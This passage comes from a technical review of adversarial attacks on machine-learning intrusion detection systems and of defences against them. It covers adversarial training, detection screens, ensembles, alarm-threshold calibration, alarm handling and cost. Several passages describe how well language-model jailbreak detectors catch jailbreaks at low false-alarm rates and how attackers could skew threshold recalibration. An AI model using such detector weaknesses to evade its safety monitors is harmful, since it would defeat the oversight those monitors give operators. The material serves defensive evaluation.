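2. The trainer labels the altered flow malicious. Under logistic regression, the IDS gives it a probability of only 0.45 of being malicious, so the error is large.
3. The trainer moves the parameters in the direction that reduces this error. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights change from 2 and $-1$ to 2.165 and $-0.753$, and the constant changes from $-0.5$ to $-0.225$.
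4. The next step starts with a new attack on the updated IDS.

The altered flow now scores 0.40, so the IDS catches it. But a benign flow at $(0.5,\,0.9)$, which scored $-0.4$ before the update, now scores 0.18 and triggers a false alert. Benign flows in the same training batch would move the boundary part of the way back, but the altered attack and the benign flow would still be hard to separate because they are only 0.1 apart.

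Studies of intrusion detection often leave out the fourth step. They attack a finished model once, add the resulting adversarial examples to the training data and train again. The retrained model has different weak points, so those examples may no longer be the worst ones for it.

Debicha tested this shorter procedure on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Before any adversarial training, the network classified 99.61% of clean records correctly, but FGSM reduced its accuracy to 14.13% and PGD to 8.85%. Debicha then trained new versions with PGD examples making up 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data. Training on examples with larger changes made the network harder to fool, up to a point, but raising the share of PGD examples helped consistently at only one attack strength. Strong enough attacks still reduced accuracy considerably. Debicha doesn't describe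 any rule that kept the attacks in this experiment from changing fields such as the protocol type, so some of the strongest attacks may not correspond to any possible connection.

### Where to use the hardened model

| Use | Label for an altered attack in training | What the altered inputs should fool | Result for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden the protected classifier | Malicious | The classifier | Benign or malicious |
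| Harden the screen | Altered | The classifier and the screen together | Pass or reject |
| Detect by disagreement | Malicious | The ordinary classifier | Reject if the ordinary and hardened classifiers differ |

Training a screen on adversarial examples doesn't necessarily harden it. Debicha's botnet screen learned from flows that fooled an IDS, but the attack never tried to make those flows look clean to the screen. A hardened screen with parameters $\phi$ has to solve a problem closer to this one:

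$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[J(\phi,\,x,\,\text{clean})+\max_{\delta:\;C(x+\delta)\ne y} J(\phi,\,x+\delta,\,\text{altered})\Big],$$

with $\delta$ again limited in size. The maximum covers only changes that fool the classifier $C$, since the screen has little reason to learn from changes that accomplish nothing. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, described earlier, trains in roughly this way, with a fresh search against its current weights.

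A single model can also both classify inputs and detect adversarial ones. In Detect & Reject, Debicha retrained five kinds of intrusion detection system with three classes (normal, abnormal and adversarial) and rejected any record classified as adversarial. All five became more robust against records made to fool a separate neural network. However, the method requires retraining the intrusion detection system.

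There is a good argument for using adversarial training even with a screen in place, because it forces the attacker to make larger changes, which should be easier for the screen to detect. The two defences would then work better together than their separate results suggest. *TAD* doesn't test this, and lists the relationship between an attack's strength and its detectability as future work. However, adversarial training also changes the classifier's activations and the alterations that fool it, so the defender has to make new adversarial examples and probably retrain the screen.

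### Detecting inputs by disagreement

A defender who doesn't want to replace the IDS can run a hardened copy beside it and flag every input on which the two disagree. Both should classify clean inputs correctly, but only the hardened copy should be right on an adversarial example that fools the ordinary IDS.

With only two classes, the models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The detection rate is the share of altered inputs on which this happens, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for clean inputs. The screen therefore misses an altered attack that both models classify as malicious, although the IDS still raises its ordinary alert. And when the hardened model correctly classifies a clean input that the ordinary model gets wrong, their disagreement counts as a false alarm.

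#### Results in *TAD*

*TAD* compares this method with its fused screen in the parallel design. It trains a second IDS on equal numbers of clean and adversarial records, then compares the two systems' answers. Averaged over the 25 pairs of training and test datasets, detection by disagreement scored 71.69% on NSL-KDD and 74.05% on CIC-IDS2017, while the fused screen scored 81.85% and 88.67%. Guessing would score about 50%.

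The averages hide an important exception. The next table uses only the tests in which training and testing each involved a single attack.

| Dataset and test | Disagreement | Fused screen |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, same attack as in training | 79.3% | 98.0% |
| NSL-KDD, different attack | 66.6% | 71.5% |
| NSL-KDD, CW after training on another attack | 56.3% | 51.6% |
| CIC-IDS2017, same attack as in training | 82.3% | 98.6% |
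| CIC-IDS2017, different attack | 68.7% | 83.4% |
| CIC-IDS2017, CW after training on another attack | 73.3% | 59.3% |

The screen's lead is largest when it has already seen the attack. When CW was absent from training, disagreement did better than the screen in all six combinations of dataset and training attack. A likely reason is that CW searches for the smallest successful change, which leaves a record barely across the ordinary IDS's boundary. Almost any second model with a slightly different boundary might classify that record correctly. If so, much of the benefit comes from having a second model, and adversarial training contributes less than the method's name suggests. *TAD* doesn't include a comparison with a second IDS trained only on clean data, which would have settled this.

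The researchers suggest that the screen did better overall because it was built for detection and inspects each group of features separately. The false alarms described above probably also contributed. The ordinary NSL-KDD model had an F1 score of only 81% on clean records, so the hardened model had many mistakes to correct.

#### Results on botnet traffic

The difference nearly disappears in the *Adv-Bot* experiments. The screen of three sub-detectors flagged 93.4% of altered botnet flows, and what Debicha calls adversarial training detection flagged 92.6%. Across the 12 combinations of botnet traffic and attacked model, the screen was never ahead by more than two percentage points, and the two methods tied in all three combinations that used Zeus and Ares traffic.

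However, the 92.6% is unlikely to be a rate of disagreement. The table shows the flows altered to fool the attacker's random forest. The second row of figures gives the highest possible disagreement rate if the hardened IDS made no mistakes.

| | Neris | Rbot | Virut | Zeus and Ares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IDS catches | 41% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| Disagreement with a perfect hardened IDS | 59% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
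| Reported for adversarial training detection | 87% | 93% | 90% | 84% |
| Reported for the dedicated screen | 88% | 94% | 91% | 84% |

For Zeus and Ares, the ordinary IDS already catches half of the altered flows, so a hardened IDS that caught all of them would disagree with it on the other half. To disagree on 84%, the hardened IDS would have to miss flows that the ordinary IDS caught, amounting to at least 34% of the altered flows. Over all 12 combinations, a hardened IDS that caught every altered flow would disagree with the ordinary IDS on an average of about 75%.

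More plausibly, Debicha counted a flow as detected whenever the hardened IDS, or possibly either IDS, classified it as malicious. The 92.6% would then measure how well the defender catches altered attacks, without measuring whether it recognises that they were altered. For a two-class IDS, that may be the more important figure, because the defender can raise an alert if either model classifies a flow as malicious, and loses only the information that someone tried to evade detection.

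Either way, a gap of 0.8 points means 8 more altered flows caught in every 1,000. That alone doesn't justify a separate ensemble. Both methods were trained on flows altered by the same algorithm that produced the test flows, and Debicha gives no false-alarm rate for the hardened IDS. A small difference in false alarms could easily matter more than catching those 8 flows. A defender who can train a second IDS should try that first, then add the ensemble only if it catches flows that the second IDS misses. The larger gaps in *TAD* are better evidence for a dedicated screen, but they apply mostly to attacks that the defender has already seen.

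### Clean accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat worse on unaltered data. Debicha found a slight loss in the NSL-KDD experiment and attributes it to the change in the decision boundary, as in the small example above. Keeping the original IDS in service avoids this loss in the IDS itself, but the loss can still cause false alarms in the disagreement method. If the two models' accuracies on clean traffic differ by one percentage point, they must disagree on at least 1% of clean flows, which means at least 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 clean flows.

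The other common objection to adversarial training is that a model trained on one family of attacks may remain vulnerable to others. *TAD* calls this the blind-spot problem and describes it as especially serious for intrusion detection, where new attacks are a main concern. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to trained screens. The fused screen in the same paper did little better than guessing against CW after training on FGSM alone.

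The usual way to protect a classifier against unfamiliar attacks is to train it on several known ones. Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe an earlier experiment with FGSM, DeepFool, CW and JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential features first. Without a defence, the attacks reduced the AUC of a group of intrusion classifiers by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CICIDS2017. After training on three of the attacks and testing on the fourth, the losses were 4% and 18%. Training on known attacks therefore gave considerable protection against an unfamiliar one, but the protection was far from complete on CICIDS2017.

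Random forests lost only 0.1% in that experiment, but this may be weak evidence that they resist attacks aimed at trees, because examples made by following a neural network's gradients often transfer poorly to tree-based models. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*, attacked tree-based models directly with HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predictions. The accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used tree model, fell from 99.76% to 13.86%, and a similar model's fell from 99.96% to 1.19%.

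Haroon and Ali built a defence from a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression, all trained on adversarial examples. They left out two algorithms that had given erratic results under attack. They report that the trained ensemble performed better on three traffic datasets, including against attacks absent from training. The test is fairly mild, because a separate neural network produced all the adversarial examples, so no attack targeted the ensemble. Three of their four attacks also build on FGSM's basic step.

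### Training ensembles against several attacks

"Ensemble adversarial training" can mean two different things. The model may learn from examples made against several other models, which prepares it for transferred attacks. Or it may learn from several attack methods. In the second case the designer has to decide how to combine the errors. If $a_i(x)$ is the version of $x$ produced by attack $i$, two common choices are

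$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,a_i(x),y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i J(\theta,a_i(x),y).$$

Adversarial training against several attacks can minimize either the average error or the maximum. If the errors under three attacks are 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4, the average is 1.0, and improving on the two easier attacks still lowers it. The maximum is 2.4, so a training step that minimizes it addresses only the hardest attack.

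*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) is one of the broadest comparisons of these methods in security. It tested 12 detectors against 15 attacks and 8 defences, using five datasets of network traffic, malware and spam. Six of the attacks use gradients, six don't, and three combine several methods. The defences were three kinds of model ensemble (trees, neural networks and a mixture of the two) and five forms of adversarial training.

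Research has found that neither combining models nor existing ensemble adversarial training guaranteed better robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence. Ensembles may still help, but a designer can't count on an improvement just because the system contains several models or was trained on several attacks. An attacker who knows the fixed mixture of attacks used in training can focus on whichever one the trained system handles worst.

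Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed average with weights $w_i$ adjusted during training. They find the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They report that the resulting models resist several attacks at once, as well as adaptive attackers. The same researchers designed both the defence and the adaptive attack, so a test by other researchers trying to break the defence would be more convincing.

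#### NashAE

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (2025), turn the adjustment of weights into a game. Their detector, NashAE, identifies malware from its encrypted network traffic. The attacker chooses weights $w_a$ for a mixture of attacks, and the defender chooses weights $w_e$ for an ensemble that can include logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a neural network. If $g$ is the attack's success rate, the game is

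$$\min_{w_e}\max_{w_a}\; g(w_e,w_a).$$

The simulated attacker can't see inside the detector, so it trains a substitute ensemble and attacks that. Because some of the substitute's members are trees, which have no useful gradient, the attacker adds random noise to the input many times and uses the changes in error to estimate which direction works best. A further step moves the altered features back to values that real traffic could have, for example by leaving measurements of the victim's own packets unchanged. Bayesian optimisation then improves each side's weights in response to the other's.

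Opposing goals don't guarantee that the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its weights alone, though Zhuang and colleagues argue that they do. Suppose one set of ensemble weights lets through 80% of attack mixture 1 and 10% of mixture 2, while another set does the reverse. Whichever set the defender chooses, the attacker picks the mixture that beats it, and the defender then wants to switch. If these are the only options, the defender can stop this cycle only by choosing at random. Choosing each set half the time limits the attacker to an average success rate of 45%. NashAE finds an approximate solution, and good weights may be useful without an exact equilibrium.

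The results are promising but hard to interpret. According to the abstract, NashAE's detection rate after 15 rounds is 58% above those of advanced methods against the strongest attacker tested. The lead given in the introduction is at least 40%, and it is unclear in both places whether the figures are relative differences or percentage points. A 40% improvement on a detection rate of 50% could mean 70% or 90%. The attacker can only reweight a fixed list of attacks, so the game doesn't prepare the ensemble for a method missing from the list.

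#### Adversarial training, squeezing and voting in one IDS

Nguyen and colleagues combined several defences in APELID+, an IDS that separates benign traffic from 11 kinds of attack. It classifies by weighted vote, with 90% of the weight on four tree-based models and 10% on a neural network. The tree-based models train on adversarial examples from two attacks that require only a model's outputs, which doubles the training set from 168,000 to 336,000 records. The neural network relies on feature squeezing, which simplifies each record before classification.

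The simplification reduces every feature to 5 bits, or 32 levels. If durations ranged from 0 to 120 seconds, each level would cover nearly 4 seconds. This would usually erase the average delay of 0.075 seconds in Debicha's botnet attack, along with any genuine difference of that size.

Nguyen and colleagues report 98.73% accuracy under a combination of attacks, and say that FGSM reduced the original system's accuracy from 99.7% to 1.14%. The 1.14% probably describes the neural network alone, since the network has only a tenth of the vote and could hardly lower the ensemble's accuracy that far if the other four models remained accurate.

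The published procedures make the 98.73% difficult to assess. To test the original system, Nguyen and colleagues altered each record separately for each of the five models, then combined the five predictions. A real attacker can send only one version, which has to fool enough of the models at once. The procedure for the defended system attacks the old models to produce training data, retrains the tree-based models, simplifies the test records and takes the vote. It includes no new attack on the retrained models, so the accuracy may show only that APELID+ resists examples made for its predecessor. It also has no step that compares predictions before and after simplification, although the paper describes flagging a record when they differ greatly. Without that step, APELID+ is a hardened classifier that simplifies its inputs but does not screen them.

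## Setting the alarm threshold and handling rejected inputs

A designer should decide how many false alarms the organisation can tolerate, then find the threshold that produces about that many. The fusion examples above rejected a flow whenever its combined score exceeded 0.5, but that threshold is arbitrary for real traffic, where nearly all flows are clean and wrongly rejecting even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

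### Calibrating on clean data

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, describe a calibration method that needs no adversarial examples:

1. Finish training the screen, including its fusion rule, and make no further changes to it.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$.
3. Run the screen on $n$ clean inputs that played no part in training, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
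4. Use the score in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, and reject any input that scores higher.
5. Measure the false-alarm rate and the detection rate on a separate set of inputs.

With 999 clean flows and a 1% target, $k$ is 990. When a new clean flow's score is ranked with these 999 scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top 10, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%.

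That 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the false-alarm rate from any one small set can be far from it. When Yun and colleagues aimed for 5% using 100 images, about one set in 20 gave a rate above 8.3%. With 2,500 images, that figure was 5.8%. Lower targets need far more data. The typical error is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$, so with 1,000 clean flows, a 0.1% target has an error as large as the target itself. With 100,000 flows, the error falls to a tenth of the target.

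*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) also sets its threshold from clean images alone, because defenders can't know which attacks they will face.

The threshold can also be chosen to maximize accuracy on a mixture of clean and altered inputs. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) used this method on CIFAR-10, with a detection rate of 95.3% and a false-alarm rate of 20.3%. If only 1% of images were altered, that detector would be right about 80% of the time, while one that passed every image would be right 99% of the time. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) rejects the accuracy rule for this reason and aims for a false-alarm rate below 5%.

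### Reporting detection at the chosen rate

AUC became popular because it compares detectors without needing a threshold. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) used it for that reason, but conceded that it isn't ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. AUC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but a practical screen can use only the lowest part of that range.

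The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far had an AUC of 79.1% against adaptive PGD on CIFAR-10. It detected 38.8% of the adversarial images at a 5% false-alarm rate and 21.5% at a 1% rate.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. One detector had an average AUC of 0.962 over 12 kinds of jailbreak, but caught only 17.4% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm target. None of the four detectors that use the language models' internal signals caught more than 41.6% on average at that target.

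A small change in the threshold can also change the detection rate sharply. For one kind of jailbreak, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A useful report therefore gives the detection rate for each attack at several low false-alarm rates. Those rates also have to be realistic. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) reports results at a 10% false-alarm rate, which would mean 100,000 false alarms per million clean inputs, although it calls for a stricter standard in future.

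### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a network produces a million flows a day, 100 of them adversarial, and the screen catches 93.4% of those. If $\pi$ is the adversarial share, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 93 | 0.9% |
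| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 93 | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 93 | 48% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 93 | 90% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a detector with a threshold strict enough to reduce false alarms will also miss more attacks. For half the alarms to be correct, $f$ must be about as small as $\pi d$, which here is less than 1 in 10,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about intrusion detection. Its example is a small network with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are correct. Reducing the detection rate to 70% lowers this only to 58%, so precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

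Axelsson doubted that staff would keep responding if half the alarms were false. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested this with intrusion detection staff.

#### What a balanced test hides

Published precision figures usually come from tests in which adversarial examples are common. The false-alarm rate behind a precision of $P$ is

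$$f=\frac{d(1-P)}{P}\cdot\frac{n_a}{n_c},$$

where $n_a$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of adversarial and clean inputs in the test. With equal numbers, 97% precision and 97% recall imply that the screen flags 3% of clean inputs. That would be about 30,000 false alarms a day on the network above, with a precision of 0.3%.

*Adv-Bot* reports that its fused screen scored about 97% on both measures for CTU-13, but it doesn't give the ratio of clean to adversarial flows in that test. If the test used all the original flows, half of them malicious, plus one altered copy of each malicious flow, it had two clean flows for every adversarial one. The false-alarm rate would then be 1.5%, or about 15,000 false alarms a day.

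Half of those clean flows would be unaltered attacks, whereas nearly all clean traffic on a real network is benign. An average of 1.5% could therefore mean any rate from 0% to 3% on benign flows. The rate may well be near the lower end, because an altered attack probably resembles its original more than it resembles benign traffic. Testing the screen on a large sample of ordinary traffic would measure the rate directly.

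Such a sample would have to be much larger than Debicha's test set, which has about 8,000 original flows across both data collections. Even if the screen flagged none of 8,000 clean flows, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as $3/8000$ at 95% confidence, or nearly 400 false alarms a day.

### Keeping several detectors within one limit

False alarms accumulate under the any-alarm rule. Five independent sub-detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, have a combined rate of 4.9%, or about 49,000 false alarms per million flows, compared with 10,000 for one sub-detector.

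A designer can keep the total false-alarm rate below 1% by allowing each sub-detector only 0.2%. This works even if their errors are related, because the total can't exceed the sum of the separate rates. But it makes every sub-detector less sensitive, and the limit is stricter than necessary if they tend to flag the same clean inputs.

Calibrating the combined score avoids this waste. For an any-alarm rule, the designer can replace each sub-detector's score with its percentile among clean scores, take the highest percentile as the combined score, and set the threshold for that score on new clean data. Yun and colleagues also convert their two scores to positions among clean scores before combining them, and they use one set of clean data for the conversion and another for the threshold.

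### When normal traffic changes

Calibration works only while new clean inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector for 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs, then tested it on clean photographs with harmless changes. The false-alarm rate was 5.2% after a change in brightness, but 35.0% after adding random noise and 78.8% after pixelation. New thresholds based on the changed photographs brought the rate to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five tests.

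A detector can turn out to be weaker than it seemed once its threshold is recalibrated. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated one jailbreak detector for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, its false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. With Llama-2, it caught 96.5% of jailbreaks but flagged 23.6% of the real users' harmless prompts. Recalibrating the threshold on real users' prompts reduced the false-alarm rate to 5.4% and detection to 57.0%.

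A detector that judges inputs in batches may tolerate small changes in the clean data better. *USAD* (2026) used clean images from a slightly different collection and allowed 1% of those batches to cause false alarms. Its two scores still detected 99.6% and 99.9% of batches altered by PGD. Batching doesn't help much when attacks are scattered through ordinary traffic. If 100 flows in a million are adversarial, a batch of 50 would usually contain none, and one that did would usually contain a single adversarial flow and 49 clean ones.

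Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes benign data as comparatively stable and malicious data as fast-changing. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, even a small change in benign traffic can sharply increase false alarms. A new backup program that produced 1,000 unusual-looking flows a day could raise them from 100 to 1,100 a day.

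Retraining the screen to recognise new attacks also changes its scores, so an old threshold may no longer give the same false-alarm rate. Berlin's method converts each new model's scores to a scale where a given value corresponds to the same false-alarm rate for every model. In one test, the relative error was at most 2.3% for rates between 10% and 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. An error of 7.2% at that rate would mean about 93 or 107 false alarms per million clean inputs instead of 100.

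Recalibrating on live traffic can let attackers raise the threshold, because some of the supposedly clean flows may be theirs. With a 0.01% false-alarm target and a million flows, about 100 flows should score above the threshold. If an attacker adds 300 altered flows that score higher than all the clean ones, the threshold will rise until about 200 of them can pass. Someone should therefore inspect the highest-scoring flows before using them for calibration.

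### What to do after an alarm

Discarding a suspicious flow record can keep an intrusion detection system (IDS) from detecting an attack without stopping the attack itself. A record that gives a connection's duration and total bytes normally describes a connection that has already ended, so the screen has to raise an alert or block further traffic instead. An image service, by contrast, can refuse a suspicious upload before acting on it.

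| Action | Effect on a legitimate user | Effect on an attack | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop or block | Loses access or has to try again | Stops it immediately | Very few false alarms, or inputs that are easy to resend |
| Quarantine for a person | Waits for a decision | Stops it if the reviewer recognises it | A few hundred alarms a day at most |
| Send to a slower model | Usually has a short delay | Stops it if the second model recognises it | More alarms than staff can review |
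| Log and pass | None | Lets it through but leaves evidence | A screen on trial, or one whose alarms are weak evidence on their own |

At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 false alarms a day would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. A slower model that rechecks the alarms could reduce that work but would add computation. Suppose it confirms 95% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones. The 10,000 false alarms would fall to 500 and the 93 correct ones to about 88, raising precision from 0.9% to 15%. The improvement will be smaller if both models make the same mistakes.

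The defender can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the intrusion-detection system useless. Waiting suits botnet detection because an infected machine contacts its server repeatedly. If a strict threshold catches only 30% of these contacts, the chance of at least one alarm in ten contacts is 97%, provided the detections are independent. They may not be, since a bot can disguise every contact in the same way. Waiting also gives the attacker more time.

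#### Weighing the two errors

A false alarm mainly affects the user whose connection fails and the staff who investigate it, while a missed attack mainly harms the organisation and the people whose data it holds. Overall accuracy treats these errors as equal, so using it to set the threshold can lead to strange choices. In tests with FGSM, Yun and colleagues got the best accuracy from a 10% false-alarm rate when half the inputs were adversarial. When 1% were adversarial, the best rate was 1%, the lowest they compared. Based on their figures, the classifier would in that case have been slightly more accurate with no screen, at about 91.8% against 91.6%.

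Comparing the extra false alarms with the extra attacks caught is more useful. If a lower threshold raises detection from 80% to 93.4% on our example network and false alarms from 0.1% to 1%, it catches about 13 more adversarial flows a day but causes about 9,000 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if missing one adversarial flow is worse than raising about 670 false alarms.

#### Attackers who want to cause alarms

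A screen that automatically blocks traffic gives an attacker a way to harm legitimate users. If many employees share one internet address, an attacker who controls one of their computers can send obviously altered traffic until the screen blocks the address for everyone. If the network accepts forged source addresses, the attacker may not need to control a computer there. Blocking a single connection or device does less damage than blocking a shared address, and a temporary block limits the harm of a wrong decision.

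An attacker can also flood the reviewers with alarms and hide a real attack among them. Axelsson cites long-standing advice to burglars to test an alarm during a building's normal hours, when guards expect false alarms. Grouping alarms by device and limiting how much of the review queue one device can fill makes flooding harder. The defender has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full, because passing everything lets attacks through and blocking everything lets the attacker shut the service down.

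## Counting what the ensemble costs

Besides the work of reviewing false alarms, an ensemble requires adversarial examples to train on, memory to hold its models and computing time for every input. A design that reduces one of these requirements may increase another.

| Cost | When the defender pays it | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Making adversarial training data | Before training and before each retraining | Number of examples and attack steps |
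| Training | At the start and at each retraining | Size of the models and number of passes through the data |
| Memory | As long as the screen runs | Every model that must be ready, including rarely used ones |
| Computation per input | For every input | The sum of all the model runs |
| Added delay | For every input | The longest chain of runs that have to happen in order |
| Upkeep | When the classifier, the traffic or the attacks change | Staff time, plus new training data and training |

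Papers on screening seldom measure all of these. *TAD* gives no run times. Debicha's thesis has a table of the time, in seconds, needed to generate 3,000 altered botnet flows, but no matching table for the *Adv-Bot* screen that detects them. Debicha acknowledges in the thesis abstract that adversarial detection makes the whole system more complex.

### Computation and delay

Suppose nine sub-detectors each take 2 milliseconds to score a flow. One processor running them in turn needs 18 milliseconds. Nine processors running them at the same time finish in 2 milliseconds, but together they still do 18 milliseconds of work. In general, if sub-detector $i$ takes time $t_i$,

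$$\text{work}=\sum_i t_i,\qquad \text{delay in sequence}=\sum_i t_i,\qquad \text{delay in parallel}=\max_i t_i.$$

Running the sub-detectors in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the electricity or processor time used. It also needs hardware with enough spare capacity, and the slowest sub-detector sets the overall delay.

The screen and the classifier can also run at the same time if the system holds back the classifier's prediction until the screen has finished. This wastes one classifier run on each rejected input, which matters little when rejections are rare. It only partly works for detectors that use the classifier's activations or prediction, because they have to wait for the classifier to produce them.

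A few milliseconds of delay usually matter more for an image service than for an intrusion detection system that reads flow records, because a flow record is complete only after the connection has ended.

### An estimate for *TAD*

The published layer sizes allow a rough estimate of the computation that the parallel screen in *TAD* adds. A layer of $n$ neurons that receives $m$ numbers needs $m\times n$ multiplications, so a layer of 256 neurons that receives the output of another 256 needs 65,536.

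In the NSL-KDD version, the IDS consists of nine small networks and a tenth that combines their answers. Each has two outputs and three hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each of the nine sub-detectors has one output and five hidden layers of 256 neurons, three copied from the IDS and two new.

| Part | Calculation | Multiplications per flow |
|---|---|---|
| Nine small IDS networks | $41\times256+9\times(2\times65{,}536+512)$ | 1,194,752 |
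| Final IDS network | $18\times256+2\times65{,}536+512$ | 136,192 |
| Whole IDS | Sum of the two rows above | 1,330,944 |
| Nine sub-detectors | $41\times256+9\times(4\times65{,}536+256)$ | 2,372,096 |

The screen needs about 1.8 times as many multiplications as the IDS it protects, so adding it raises the total to about 2.8 times the original. These figures are estimated from the design rather than measured, and they assume that each of the 41 features enters as one number and that each small network passes both its outputs to the final one. Neither assumption changes the estimate much, because nearly all the multiplications occur between hidden layers. If only those are counted, the ratio for $g$ feature groups is $2g/(g+1)$, which gives 1.8 for nine groups and about 1.7 for the five used with CIC-IDS2017.

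Half of the screen's computation comes from copying the IDS's layers. If the sub-detectors read the original layers' outputs instead, they would need only about 1.2 million multiplications. But the layers would then have to stay frozen to protect the IDS, and in the serial design, freezing the layers lowered the sub-detectors' accuracy by more than 10 points.

The serial screen's extra computation is harder to justify. By the same method, its three sub-detectors need about 622,000 multiplications, 4.4 times the IDS's 142,000. Fusing them raised average accuracy on NSL-KDD by only 0.7 points over the best sub-detector, which alone would need at most 1.9 times as many multiplications as the IDS.

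Even the parallel screen needs little computation and memory in absolute terms. Screening a million flows a day takes about 2.4 trillion multiplications. A processor that performed 10 billion a second would finish in four minutes, although starting many small calculations separately would add to that. The weights would occupy about 9.5 megabytes at four bytes each. Staff would need 333 hours to review the 10,000 daily false alarms in the earlier example. On a network of this size, a sub-detector that noticeably reduces false alarms would save far more staff time than it adds in computing time.

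Computation becomes important on much busier networks. At 100,000 flows a second, the same screen would occupy about 24 such processors.

### Measured run times

The most complete timings come from Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector for vision-language models. They processed one image at a time on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The times include encoding the image, computing the features and running the detector, but not loading the data or the models.

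| Detector | CIFAR-10, milliseconds per image | STL-10, milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence alone | 5.88 | 5.84 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 6.01 | 6.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.12 | 6.19 |
| Response profile, original image only | 12.83 | 12.89 |
| Response profile, original and three changed copies | 29.27 | 30.05 |

A service that already runs the encoder spends roughly 5.88 milliseconds on each image, so adding the full detector makes each image take about five times as long. One A100 would handle 34 images a second instead of 170. The distance methods add less than half a millisecond.

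In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's formula, encoder runs account for most of the computation, but the measurements only partly support this. The version with no copies runs the encoder once, just like the confidence score, yet takes 7 milliseconds longer, so calculating the profile takes longer than running the encoder. Each of the three copies adds about 5.5 milliseconds, close to the time of a separate encoder run. Sending all four images through the encoder as a batch might reduce the delay, but it wouldn't reduce the number of multiplications.

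The copies do improve detection. In the earlier CIFAR-10 test, the full detector caught 92.9% of altered images, compared with 86.6% for the closest version without the copies. The extra 16 milliseconds therefore gave about 6 more detections per 100 altered images.

#### Multiplying copies by models

The number of model runs can rise faster when a design combines several copies of the input with several models. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) describes XEnsemble, which removes noise from an image in $k$ different ways and sends every version to $n$ models. It returns an answer if the models agree closely enough and flags the image otherwise. The denoised versions take $k\times n$ model runs, and the published procedure also sends the original image to every model, which brings the total to $(k+1)\times n$.

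The version tested on CIFAR-10 made three cleaned copies and used four models, including the protected one, so it needed 12 to 16 model runs for each image instead of one. Wei and Liu give no run time for it. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, the best single added model correctly classified 68% of the altered images on average, the four models together corrected or flagged 87%, and adding the cleaned copies raised this to 97%.

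These averages come from 100 images per attack, so small differences mean little. The improvement from 87% to 97% is still substantial, and it required three to four times as many model runs.

#### Running only some of the models

*StratDef* (2022) compares defences for malware detection by sending each one more than 1,000 queries in a row. Voting took longer and used more memory than *StratDef*'s method because it runs every model for each prediction. One model in a voting ensemble needed more than 0.7 gigabytes by itself. *StratDef* was about as fast as single-model defences, and on average faster than an adversarially trained random forest.

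An IDS can save computation in a similar way. Paya, Arroni and colleagues (2024), in *Apollon*, keep a collection of classifiers and choose one, or a group of them, for each network request. The choice uses Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. For each option, keep a probability distribution that describes how well it may perform.
2. Draw a random value from each distribution.
3. Use the option with the highest value.
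4. Update that option's distribution according to the result.

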